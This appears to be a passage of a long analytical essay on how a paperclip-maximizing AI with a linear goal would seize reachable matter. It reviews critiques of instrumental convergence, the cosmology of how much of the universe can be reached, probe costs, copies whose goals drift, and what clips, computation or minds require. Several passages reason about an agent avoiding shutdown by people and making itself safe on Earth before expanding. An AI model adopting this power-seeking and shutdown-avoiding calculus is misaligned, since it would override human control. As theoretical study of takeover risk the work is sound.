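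Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result about indifference plausible but not very novel. He gives the example that he cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also expect their theorems to look trivial to anyone already convinced by Omohundro. The model is still useful because it makes the argument's assumptions explicit. The agent values only the final states of regions, so it cannot count a way of acquiring matter as bad in itself. The regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The agent is outside the world it acts on, and it finds the best strategy however hard the search is.

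### Limits of place and time, and thrift

Many goals do not treat all places and times alike. But a superintelligence that cares only about its home planet could still use distant matter to defend the planet, or to build computers that plan better uses for it. Bostrom thinks this could go on indefinitely, even with steeply falling returns, because further resources would keep getting easier to acquire.

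That requires the material and risk involved in expanding to fall at least as fast as the returns. Self-copying probes solve the material problem, but they leave some risk that a faulty probe will turn into an enemy. A linear agent would gain a galaxy's worth of paperclips by taking that risk, while the home-planet agent would gain only a slightly better plan or a slightly thicker wall, so even a small danger could be enough to keep it at home.

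An agent might also discount the future, so that a paperclip next year is worth less than one today. Bostrom says such an agent would still keep expanding, even though the speed of light limits how fast its territory can grow and exponential discounting eventually outruns that growth. His reason is that discounting reduces the present value of the resources spent on a later probe as much as the present value of what the probe brings in, up to a constant factor.

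The constant factor still matters a great deal, because it includes the delay between spending resources on a probe and benefiting from it. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives ten years after launch keeps about 90 per cent of its value, so the agent could spread from one star to the next. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so a probe would take at least 2.5 million years to reach it. Over that time, the same rate divides the benefit by a number with more than 10,000 digits, and no galaxy holds enough matter to make up for that. The agent might fill the Milky Way and never launch a probe to Andromeda, however long it waited.

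A goal measured in Yudkowsky's clip-seconds does not discount the future, but earlier clips count for slightly more, because a clip made a billion years late has a billion fewer years to exist. The agent therefore has a reason to hurry, but if it expects clips to last for trillions of years, the delay gives it hardly any reason to stop.

LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that wants to use as few resources as possible and so would not expand. But a paperclip maximizer whose goal also includes a penalty for using matter may still expand. If each tonne yields a units of value in clips and carries a penalty of b, then R tonnes are worth (a − b)R. This is still linear, so the agent takes everything if a is larger than b and nothing if a is smaller. To make the agent stop partway, the penalty has to grow faster than the yield. With a total penalty of bR², for example, the agent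 stops at a/(2b) tonnes.

### When taking a region costs too much

Bostrom names two situations in which expansion may not be worthwhile. The first is when an agent can't easily travel through space or turn raw matter into something useful, so it may do better by using its resources at home. A linear agent would treat this only as a reason to improve its technology first. The second is when an agent has, or may have, competitors. If it starts late, others may already have secured everything within its reach, and if it isn't sure whether it has rivals, it faces strategic questions that Bostrom thinks nobody yet fully understands.

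Under the marginal rule, a rival's defences add to c. Where two equally strong agents meet, fighting over the next star could easily use up more matter and energy than either would gain from it. Similarly, the agent described by Benson-Tilsen and Soares trades for as long as trade brings in more than force would. "All reachable matter" therefore means all the matter that the agent can reach and take at a net gain, which may be less than everything its probes could physically get to.

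### Copies that drift apart

An agent spread over millions of light years might also come into conflict with itself. Keith Henson raised this problem in an email discussion in February 2004, and Yudkowsky (2004) replied in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*. Yudkowsky had claimed that distant parts of a paperclip maximizer would not come into conflict, since "the target is constant, only the aim gets updated". Henson objected that widely separated AIs would be working from different information. He imagined two galaxies on a collision course, each steered by an AI. Each galaxy can dodge left or right, but the correct choice depends on what the other does, and a message between them takes millions of years. They could keep moving into each other's path, like two people trying to pass on a pavement.

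Yudkowsky's solution had both AIs keep an identical copy of a simple "reference mind" in storage. Each AI strips its data down to what the other could also see and feeds the result to the reference mind. Because both copies receive the same input, they produce the same high-level plan, perhaps that one galaxy goes left and the other right. Each AI then carries out its part using everything it knows locally. The drawback is that the plan ignores information only one side has. Yudkowsky admitted that this might not be the best method, and said that the more the outcome depends on perfect coordination, the more private information each side should discard so that the other can predict it.

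Badly coordinated copies would still make paperclips as long as they all wanted the same thing, but copies that come to want different things are a harder problem. Henson suggested that a paperclip AI might begin to think about what paperclips are for, switch from metal to plastic, move on to report covers and end up making magnetic media. Yudkowsky asked why any of that would matter to a mind that wants only paperclips. His reply assumes a system that keeps its beliefs about the world separate from its goal, and he guessed that Henson had in mind something like reinforcement on neural nets, which doesn't separate them cleanly. In such a system, learning about a new galaxy could change what it wants. Even with a clean separation, two copies might disagree about whether a plastic clip counts as a paperclip.

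*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If this is right, the agent can't rely on its copies' rationality to keep them loyal. Omohundro thinks that agents usually would preserve their goals, but he describes an exception that he credits to Carl Shulman. In a conflict, an agent can deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting them see it. Copies on a contested frontier might therefore end up with goals that the copies at home don't share. Omohundro also expects each copy to be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others', which would make it harder for them to trust one another.

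Suppose each new probe has a 1 per cent chance of losing the goal and passes the loss on to its descendants. After 73 generations, about 48 per cent of the probes would still want paperclips. If the others merely wasted their regions, a linear agent would accept the loss, since half the universe is far better than none of it. If they turned hostile, a single launch would still be worthwhile unless a hostile probe destroyed more than 99 times what a loyal one gained. A hostile probe that copied itself could do that much damage. The agent would then have a strong reason to delay launching until its copying was far more reliable, even though some matter would move out of reach in the meantime.

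### Other things the agent values

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An agent that wants only paperclips has no such scruples. If an agent has a linear goal but also has some scruples, what it would do depends on the form those scruples take.

If a scruple is one more term in the sum, with a fixed maximum size, then by the third theorem a large enough gain elsewhere outweighs it. Thorstad objects that designers choose the weights. In the Bit Universe, they could give the region where people live a very large weight, and resources would then flow into it. This helps people only if the agent counts something they want in that region, since an agent that gave a very large weight to paperclips on Earth would cover Earth in paperclips.

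Thorstad also proposes that the agent estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act morally non-catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ or γ². This is a weak safeguard when the goal is linear. Suppose γ is one in a billion for seizing the affectable universe and 1 for staying with a single star. Even with γ², which is 10⁻¹⁸ for the seizure, the universe's 10²² stars still count as 10,000. The agent therefore prefers the seizure to keeping one star.

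His other version, in which the agent ignores every act whose γ falls below some threshold, would work much better, because no payoff could make the agent reconsider an excluded act. Bostrom mentions similar restraints. A superintelligence might leave a technology undeveloped because it has a final value that requires it to abstain, or because it has made a binding commitment. Thorstad also suggests putting a ceiling on utility, which would restrain the agent by making its goal no longer linear.

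### Typical goals and linear ones

The best-known philosophical criticisms of instrumental convergence are about agents whose goals nobody has specified. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia with randomly chosen desires. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a score independent of the others. Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one.

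When Sia has more options or a series of decisions to make, she does lean towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that lead to further choices and, in many cases, keeping her desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, and warns against treating the bias towards further choices as a desire for survival. For example, Sia might have to choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, after which, if she survives, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, random desires make her more likely to pull the trigger.

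Resources have no special appeal to Sia because her desires are random. Her score for a world in which she owns a million stars is unrelated to her score for a world in which she owns none. A paperclip maximizer's scores rise in proportion to the number of clips, and it can make more clips if it controls more matter. Very few random assignments of scores would have that pattern, so we can infer little about how a paperclip maximizer would behave from a result about random desires.

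Gallow also objects that a thing can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. He could do a lot with a billion dollars, but he won't try to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take. Saying that a superintelligence like Sia would give up little to get resources already assumes something about her desires, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on what she wants. She might enjoy calculating pi so much that she would rather not take a break to collect atoms. The objection is fair when her desires are unknown, but if an agent wants only paperclips, we also know what it counts as a drawback. Time, fuel and danger matter to it only through their effect on how many paperclips it gets.

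In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and argues that Bostrom's argument requires an answer. This may be hard to settle for an arbitrary goal, but for a maximizer with a linear goal, an action promotes the goal if it raises the expected total.

Thorstad also separates what is useful to agents from what they will pursue, and thinks the leading arguments fail to show that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. If an agent has a linear goal, the marginal rule explains both why it would pursue resources and how far it would go, since it keeps acquiring them as long as it gains more than it uses up.

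Thorstad's criticism of a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues shows the same difference. Turner's group assign rewards to the states of a simple world and then swap those rewards between states. Keeping options open is optimal under at least as many of the resulting arrangements as shutting down is, because shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that entering it is optimal under most arrangements. Either there is an easy way to make AI systems harmless, or counting arrangements is a poor guide to what a sophisticated agent would do. A paperclip maximizer would stay out of Dreamland however many states it had, because none of them contains a paperclip.

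Thorstad, following Gallow, concludes that showing that agents will seek dangerous amounts of power requires substantive assumptions about what those agents are like. A linear goal is a very strong assumption, so the criticisms mainly concern how likely any real system is to have one. Random sampling can't settle that, because developers don't pick goals at random. Gallow grants that a system trained for a particular task may well be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want, and he calls for empirical work on what future AI systems will desire, if they desire anything at all.

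## How much matter and energy could be reached

The universe may be infinite, but an agent starting from Earth can reach only a finite part of it, even if it travels at the speed of light and never stops, because space is expanding and the expansion is speeding up. Galaxies move apart like marks on a rubber band as it stretches. An ant walking along the band passes fewer and fewer marks per minute because the gaps ahead of it keep widening. The ant still reaches every mark eventually if the band lengthens at a steady speed, but if the band keeps doubling in length at regular intervals, some marks stay out of reach forever.

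Cosmologists describe the stretching with a scale factor, a(t), which is the size of cosmic distances at time t relative to today. Measured in today's distances, the farthest that light leaving Earth now can ever get is

D = ∫ c dt / a(t),

where c is the speed of light and the integral runs from now into the infinite future. In the standard model of cosmology, a(t) approaches a steady doubling every 12 billion years. Light then crosses half as much of today's map in each 12 billion years as it did in the 12 billion before. A sum of the form 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never gets past 2, so D is finite. If the doubling were exact from today onwards, D would be 17.3 billion light years. The universe hasn't quite settled into that pattern, and Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates 16.5 billion.

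The affectable universe is the sphere of that radius around Earth. Its 20 billion or so galaxies hold between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Ord gives the average star half the mass of the Sun, so 10²² stars hold about 1.7 × 10²⁷ planets' worth of matter, half the earlier estimate, which assumed stars as heavy as the Sun. (Far more matter lies outside stars, as dark matter or very thin gas, though an agent might find no use for it.)

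The observable universe extends 46.4 billion light years from Earth, but less than 5 per cent of its galaxies are within reach. We can see the rest because their light set out long ago, when everything was closer together. Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away are receding faster than light, but an agent could still reach some of them. The expanding space behind a signal carries it away from Earth faster and faster, so it can sometimes catch up with such a galaxy.

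An agent that has to bring matter home can use much less. Nothing sent farther than half the radius of the reachable universe can return, and the sphere within that distance holds only about 2 billion galaxies. This limit would apply to a machine that counted only paperclips on Earth, but not to an ordinary paperclip maximizer, which can leave its clips wherever it makes them.

Slower probes also reach much less matter. A probe that travels at a constant fraction f of light speed gets f times as far as light, and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so the probe reaches f³ of the matter that light could reach. At a tenth of light speed, it reaches a thousandth of the total, or about 20 million galaxies. At half of light speed it reaches an eighth, and at 99 per cent of light speed it reaches 97 per cent. Below about 0.2 per cent of light speed, a probe launched from Earth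 could not easily leave the Milky Way.

A probe that coasts reaches fewer galaxies than one that maintains its speed, because the expansion of space gradually slows it relative to the galaxies it passes. To maintain its speed, a probe has to fire its engines or stop at galaxies along the way and set off again. At half of light speed, this brings about seven times as many galaxies within reach.

### From Mercury to other galaxies

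By the marginal rule, whether a linear agent should take a distant galaxy depends on the resources needed to do so. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate these in *Eternity in six hours*. They were trying to explain why no aliens have turned up, but a paperclip maximizer could follow the plan they describe. They assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything that happens in nature, and to automate any task they can perform.

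The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to mine the planet and throw the material into space, where other machines turn it into mirrors and engines that orbit the Sun and beam energy back to the mine. Each new collector adds power, which speeds up the mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes useful power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, and that half of the planet is suitable for collectors. Each batch of material takes five years to process and put into orbit. On these assumptions, the machines dismantle Mercury in a little over 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

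The Sun gives off enough energy in about 80 minutes to pull Mercury apart against its own gravity, so nearly all of the 31 years goes into building up equipment. Mercury also has plenty of material. Half the planet, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would make a layer of iron half a millimetre thick, and mirrors could be far thinner.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume the self-copying payload weighs 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They argue that such a small mass is plausible because an acorn weighing a gram can grow into an oak that makes more acorns. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, so they repeat the calculation with a payload of 500 tonnes, the mass in a detailed design from 1980.

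Launching the probes is relatively easy because the launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, stay at home. Slowing down is harder. The probe has to carry fuel for braking, and more fuel to brake that fuel. The relativistic rocket equation gives the speed Δv that a rocket can lose:

Δv = c × tanh(I × ln(m₀/m₁)),

where m₀ is the mass before braking, m₁ is the payload and I is the speed of the exhaust as a fraction of light speed. I is about 0.04 for nuclear fission, 0.08 for fusion and 0.57 for matter and antimatter. Because the masses appear inside a logarithm, a modest increase in speed can require an enormous increase in fuel. To stop 30 grams from half of light speed, a fission rocket needs to weigh about 31 tonnes. To stop it from 99 per cent, the rocket would have to be heavier than Jupiter.

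Armstrong and Sandberg therefore pair each speed with a rocket that can manage it. The launch time in the table is how long the collectors would take to supply the energy for every probe if they did nothing else.

| Launch speed | Rocket for braking | Mass of each probe | Distance reached (billion light years) | Bright galaxies reached | Launch time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 30 minutes |
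| 80% of light | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the paper's title is the launch time for fusion-powered probes. With the 500-tonne payload, launch times rise to between about 900 and 11,400 years. The galaxy counts are lower than those obtained by scaling Ord's 20 billion with the cube law, because these probes coast and Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

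The marginal rule depends on the resources needed per galaxy. In the fusion case, two probes for one galaxy require as much energy as the Sun puts out in about 28 millionths of a second, and all the probes together have less than a ten-billionth of Mercury's mass. Even if the energy needed were a billion times higher, each galaxy would require only about eight hours of the Sun's output and would provide billions of stars. If the plan works at all, a linear agent would make the same decision despite almost any plausible error in the estimated resources.

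Whether it works is less certain. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the most vulnerable. At 99 per cent of light speed, a collision with a speck weighing about a billionth of a gram releases as much energy as a grenade. The number of probes to launch so that one can be expected to arrive is

R = e^(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the density of dangerous specks. For the farthest galaxies R comes to about 31, which they round up to 40. With ten times as much dust, the exponent would be ten times larger and R would be about 700 trillion. Shorter hops would solve much of this problem, because over a tenth of the distance R falls back to 31, and the survivors can build replacements before the next hop.

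Hops require more generations of probes, though, which gives the goal more chances to be lost in copying. Armstrong and Sandberg would send probes directly to every galaxy, so two or three generations are enough to reach every star. If each new probe had a 1 per cent chance of losing its goal, 97 per cent would still have the paperclip goal after three generations, compared with 48 per cent after the 73 generations of doubling considered earlier. But a direct flight to a distant galaxy requires a machine that still works after billions of years, whereas a hop between neighbouring groups of galaxies takes millions. An agent would have to weigh the risk of copying errors against the risk of hardware failure.

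### The price of waiting

Each year of delay shrinks the radius of the affectable universe by about one light year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the fraction lost is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year. For longer delays, his estimates leave roughly these shares of the galaxies within reach:

| Launch put off by | Share still within reach |
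|---|---|
| A million years | 99.98% |
| Ten million years | 99.8% |
| A hundred million years | 98% |
| A billion years | 80% |
| Ten billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | 0.0000003% |

After 150 billion years only the Local Group is left, the 55 galaxies, including the Milky Way, that gravity holds together against the expansion.

Three galaxies a year means thousands of stars every second, and people who want as many happy lives as possible may find that appalling. A linear maximizer would compare it with what a year's wait could gain. Suppose the agent would succeed with probability p if it launched now and with probability q if it launched a year later. It should wait if

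q × (1 − 1/5,000,000,000) > p,

so q needs to be larger than p by only a little over one part in 5 billion. Raising the chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent is a gain of one part in 50, which would repay a wait of nearly 100 million years. An agent worried about hostile copies could spend a million years making its copying more reliable and lose only one galaxy in 5,000.

Faster probes are also worth waiting for. The matter within reach grows with the cube of probe speed, so a speed gain of one part in 15 billion makes up for a year's delay. Going from 50 to 80 per cent of light speed roughly quadruples that matter, so a maximizer could wait several billion years for the faster probes and still reach more than by launching the slower ones at once.

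Waiting also gives others time to shut the agent down, in addition to letting galaxies recede out of reach. If the chance of a shutdown is one in a million each year, the expected loss from that risk over a year is about 5,000 times the loss from receding galaxies. Omohundro's point that an agent has reason to hurry therefore applies mostly to nearby threats and competitors. A paperclip maximizer that had made itself safe on Earth could expand slowly into the rest of the universe and lose little by it.

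### If dark energy is fading

These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown component that makes the universe's expansion accelerate, has a constant density. This means that w, its pressure divided by its energy density, is −1. If w has a fixed value above −1, the scale factor eventually grows as t raised to the power 2/(3(1 + w)) as long as dark energy dominates. If w is between −1 and −1/3, that power is greater than 1, so the expansion accelerates and D is finite. If w is above −1/3, light can eventually pass any number of galaxies. If w is below −1, the expansion tears apart galaxies, then planets and finally atoms within a finite time.

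In March 2025, the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, presented three years of data suggesting that dark energy is getting weaker. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, compares this to a racing driver easing off the accelerator, so that the car still gains speed but less quickly.

The strength of the evidence for changing dark energy depends on which data are combined. In 2025, DESI's map and the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang, together gave a preference of 3.1 sigma. Chance alone would produce a result that extreme about once in 500 tries. Adding supernovae raised the preference to 4.2 sigma (Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues, 2025, *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*), which chance would produce about once in 40,000 tries.

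More recent work also favors changing dark energy, but less strongly. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (Forero-Sánchez, Novell-Masot and colleagues, 2026) finds that DESI's data alone fit a constant dark energy. Adding the microwave background gives a 2.8 sigma preference for change, which rises to 3.1 sigma when a recalibrated set of supernovae is also added. The analysis includes a new measurement of how galaxies cluster in threes, which consistently weakens the case for change. *Supernovae Unite* (2026), a study of the galaxies in which supernovae occur, reports that three separate supernova collections agree with one another and that each leads to a preference for change of about 3 sigma.

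Cosmologists disagree about this result. Schilling quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is very convinced by it. The DESI team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000. George Efstathiou of Cambridge thinks the chance that the team's interpretation is right is even smaller.

If dark energy really is fading, the limit on reachable matter could disappear. The usual way to describe a changing w is a straight line,

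w = w₀ + (1 − a)wₐ,

where w₀ is its value today and wₐ sets how fast it changes. Tucker (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, fits this line to 2,884 supernovae together with galaxy maps and the microwave background, and gets w₀ = −0.861 and wₐ = −0.60. Extending the line into the future, the expansion stops accelerating once cosmic distances have grown by about 80 per cent. Dark energy then dwindles to almost nothing, and light can travel past galaxies without limit. But the line is a convenient summary of the past, and nobody has a physical reason to expect w to follow it for billions of years.

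A model with some physics in it can give a different future. Gialamas (2026), in *Evolving dark energy after DESI*, treats dark energy as a field rolling down a slope towards a minimum. If the energy at the minimum is negative, the universe eventually stops expanding and collapses. Given the data and his starting assumptions, Gialamas finds a 93.8 per cent probability that it is negative. The best-fitting version of the model, however, has a minimum that is not negative, so the universe does not collapse. It also requires the field to have started almost exactly at the top of the slope, for no known reason. With DESI's first-year data, most of the preference for changing dark energy vanished when Gialamas and his colleagues left out 194 nearby supernovae, but the three-year data show a preference even without any supernovae.

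The model gives no date for the collapse, so an agent couldn't use it to work out how many galaxies it could reach before then. A collapse would matter most to a maximizer that counts clip-seconds, because it would destroy every clip and give the agent a deadline. An endless, slowing expansion would be better for this maximizer, but perhaps by less than it seems. Ord observes that most matter may decay before a probe could reach it, and that in a large enough universe, other civilizations would eventually block expansion in every direction.

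The agent could spend a thousand years measuring dark energy before its first launch and lose only one part in 5 million of the galaxies it could have reached.

### Rivals for the same galaxies

If launching probes takes as few resources as Armstrong and Sandberg calculate, another civilization may already have done it. They count about 2.6 million galaxies from which probes could have reached Earth by now if launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if launched five billion years ago at 99 per cent of the speed of light. Nobody has seen any sign of such probes.

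Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, asks how rare such launches must be for any of the universe to remain empty. In his model, every galaxy has the same small chance per year of producing a wave of self-copying machines, and the first waves can start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. Each wave spreads in all directions at a fixed speed and prevents new civilizations from arising in the galaxies it reaches. If the waves travel at a tenth of light speed, they have filled half the universe by today if one galaxy in a million has ever produced a wave. If they travel near light speed, one galaxy in a billion is enough.

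Kipping assumes a lower density of galaxies than Ord does, so by his figures a billion galaxies is nearly a fifth of the affectable universe. About five launches in a region the size of the affectable universe would therefore fill half of it. An agent on Earth could expect to have nearly all of the affectable universe to itself only if launches are even rarer than that.

Anyone who asks whether expanding civilizations are rare must live in a region they have not reached, however few such regions there are, so the fact that Earth is untouched does not prove that they are rare. Kipping shows that what we can infer depends on a disputed choice in anthropic reasoning, the study of what people can learn from the fact that they exist. One approach treats people as a random sample of the observers who actually exist, which makes their existence weak evidence about how full the universe is. Another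 favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. If civilizations like ours arise in proportion to the rate at which waves of expansion are launched, the number of observers is greatest when the waves have filled about 63 per cent of the universe, because lower rates mean too few civilizations and at higher rates the waves leave too little room for them. Kipping calls this a heuristic, and it ignores how many stars will form in the future.

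In 2021 Robin Hanson and colleagues published another model of this kind, about "grabby" civilizations, which expand and take over the regions they reach. Kipping notes that it assumes intelligent life must pass through several very unlikely evolutionary steps, an idea other researchers have forcefully challenged. He built his own model with only a launch rate, a speed and a starting date so that it would not depend on any such account of evolution.

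A maximizer's rivals need not be maximizers themselves. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilization with no use for distant galaxies might still send probes to all of them, to keep its own dissidents from escaping there or to stop anyone else from taking them first. A maximizer might also get little warning of a rival's approach. Ord calculates that a civilization expanding at half the speed of light would already have covered half the distance to Earth by the time anyone here could see it, and that one expanding at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as it became visible.

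The agent loses more by waiting if it has rivals. Suppose equally fast competitors surround it at a distance of 2 billion light years and are setting out now. If the agent also leaves now, the frontiers meet about a billion light years away in every direction. Near light speed, each year it waits moves its frontier inwards by half a light year, so it loses about one part in 700 million of its territory. That is roughly eight times the loss from the expansion of space, but a gain of just over one part in 700 million in its chance of success would still make up for it.

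## What paperclips, computations and happy minds each require

An agent's score depends on how many of the things it values it can make from each tonne of matter or joule of energy, whatever the size of its territory. Beren (2026) argues in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* that letting galaxies slip out of reach loses an immense amount of value, provided that our ability to realize our values is proportional to the free energy we can reach. That condition fits some goals well, but for others, matter runs out before energy does. Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2024) likewise treat starlight and mass as separate limits on growth in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*.

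Suppose each item takes m kilograms of matter and e joules of energy. An agent with M kilograms and E joules can then make

N = min(M/m, E/e)

items. Doubling both M and E doubles N, so the goal is linear in matter and energy together. If the agent already has more energy than it can use, doubling only the energy adds nothing.

### Paperclips

Earth has a mass of about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, and roughly a third of that is iron, mostly in the core. At one gram each, the iron would make 2 × 10²⁷ paperclips, or about 250 million billion for every person alive. Melting that much iron takes about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two hours. Digging it out of the core takes more, but still only days of the Sun's output, so a paperclip maximizer would run out of iron long before it ran out of energy.

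Stars contain much less iron per tonne than Earth does. The Sun is only about a thousandth iron, so an agent that can use only existing iron would get about 1/250 as many clips from a tonne of Sun as from a tonne of Earth. But massive stars fuse lighter elements into iron, and an agent that learned to do the same could turn nearly a whole star into steel. Fusing a gram of hydrogen into iron would also release enough energy to melt several hundred million clips.

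A planet-sized heap of paperclips would crush the clips in the middle, so the agent would have to store them in many smaller heaps, which it has plenty of space to do.

A one-gram paperclip is wastefully large if the goal is to make as many as possible. A clip a tenth as long, wide and thick takes a thousandth of the steel. If a paperclip has to hold two sheets of ordinary paper together, it probably can't be much shorter than a millimetre. If it only has to have the right shape, a thousand atoms might be enough. A thousand iron atoms weigh about 10⁻¹⁹ grams, so Earth's iron would make about 2 × 10⁴⁶ of these clips. That is about 40 times the number of one-gram clips that could be made by turning all the stars in a galaxy into steel.

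So the definition of a paperclip can affect the final count more than whether the agent takes a planet or a galaxy. A programmer thinking of office stationery would probably not consider the thousand-atom version. An agent that finds a smaller design still has as much reason to expand, because the gains multiply. If each tonne makes a trillion times as many clips, the next planet also yields a trillion times as many.

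For a goal measured in Yudkowsky's clip-seconds, the best clip is the one that lasts longest per gram. The agent should make clips ten times as heavy if they keep their shape a hundred times as long.

### Computations

A computer can use the same matter over and over, so an agent that counts computations is more likely to run out of energy. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. Erasing a bit means taking a memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 and setting it to 0 regardless. Two possible states become one, and the lost disorder has to go somewhere else, usually into the surroundings as heat. At temperature T, this takes at least

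E = kT ln 2

joules per bit, where k is now Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

At 300 kelvin, a warm summer's day, a joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, a figure that Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) gives in older units. The coldest surroundings available for free over most of the universe today are the cosmic microwave background, at 2.7 kelvin. The minimum there is

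1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 2.7 × 0.693 = 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules,

so a joule erases about 110 times as many bits as at 300 kelvin. The Sun's whole output could then erase about 1.5 × 10⁴⁹ bits a second.

A machine running on that much power can't easily stay that cold, because cold objects radiate heat very slowly. Radiating the Sun's output at 4 kelvin would take a spherical surface about a sixth of a light year in radius. The mass of all the Sun's planets, spread over that sphere, would come to less than a tenth of a gram per square metre. An agent that saves energy by computing in the cold may therefore run short of matter.

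Landauer's limit applies to erasing bits, and a computer can avoid most erasing by storing every intermediate result, copying out the answer and then running the calculation backwards to clear its memory. In principle, these reversible steps have no minimum energy requirement. But real machines make errors, and correcting an error means erasing the wrong bit, so even a reversible computer eventually uses up its energy supply.

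### Waiting for the universe to cool

The temperature of the background radiation halves each time the expansion of space doubles cosmic distances. By Ord's figures, in 500 billion years erasing a bit at the background temperature will take a trillionth of the energy it takes today. The cooling stops after about 1.4 trillion years, at roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, because accelerating expansion produces a faint radiation that never fades. A joule would then be enough to erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now.

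Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković propose in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that a civilization that wants as much computation as possible should expand early, secure its raw materials and then do almost nothing until the universe is cold. They call this aestivation, the summer counterpart of hibernation, and suggest it as a reason why nobody has seen aliens. At the universe's final temperature, converting Earth's mass to energy would power more computation than the entire observable universe could power today.

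In practice the gain would be far smaller. Every erased bit warms the computer, and near the final temperature even a machine the size of a supercluster of galaxies would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from one bit. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, most errors in stored bits come from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling doesn't prevent. Sandberg and colleagues therefore consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, which reduces the gain over computing at today's background temperature from 10³⁰ to about 270 million.

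A supercluster's matter would last 5.7 × 10⁴⁴ years at that rate, and protons may decay long before then. If the agent had only 10³³ years, it would have to compute faster and so run hotter, at nearly 8 millionths of a kelvin. It would then gain a factor of about 360,000.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the agent needn't sit idle at all. The argument for waiting assumes that the disorder from erased bits has to go into the background radiation. But today's universe is full of things that are not in equilibrium with one another, and these can absorb disorder too. If an engine connects a hot object to a cold one, the heat flowing through it can power erasures until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits the agent can erase this way is at most

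(S_max − S)/(k ln 2),

where S is the present entropy of the objects, a measure of their disorder, and S_max is the highest entropy they could have with the same total energy. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in this formula, so the agent can erase as many bits today as it could in a trillion years.

Waiting helps the agent only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has exhausted every usable difference within it. The only difference left is then between that matter and the cooling sky, and waiting brings the large gain that Sandberg and colleagues describe. The agent can compute earlier without losing this gain as long as it keeps its waste heat out of the sky. For example, it could build a large empty box now, let it fill with background radiation, and use the box later as a separate reservoir.

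Bennett and colleagues seem to be right about the thermodynamics, and their reply strengthens the case for expansion. Even cold, inert matter would be useful for making boxes. They apply the same reasoning to projects that move matter into particular shapes, such as galaxy-sized works of art, so it also applies to paperclips. A paperclip maximizer would gain less from it, since energy doesn't limit its output. Bennett and colleagues are also unsure that the late gain would still exist in a more realistic model of the universe, where heat passes ever more slowly into a thinning background.

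### Happy minds

If a happy mind can run on a computer, a goal of having as many happy minds as possible is mostly a goal about computation. (Whether more happy minds are better is a separate question.) Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) estimates that at least 10⁵⁸ human lives could exist in this form. The estimate uses five numbers:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Stars that probes could reach at 99% of light speed | 2 × 10²⁰ |
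| Operations per second powered by each star | 10⁴⁷ |
| Time for which a typical star shines | 10¹⁸ seconds |
| Operations per second to run one human mind | 10¹⁸ |
| Length of a life | 100 years, or 3 × 10⁹ seconds |

Multiplying the first three figures gives 2 × 10⁸⁵ operations. A life takes 10¹⁸ × 3 × 10⁹ = 3 × 10²⁷ operations, so this is enough for about 7 × 10⁵⁷ lives, which rounds to 10⁵⁸.

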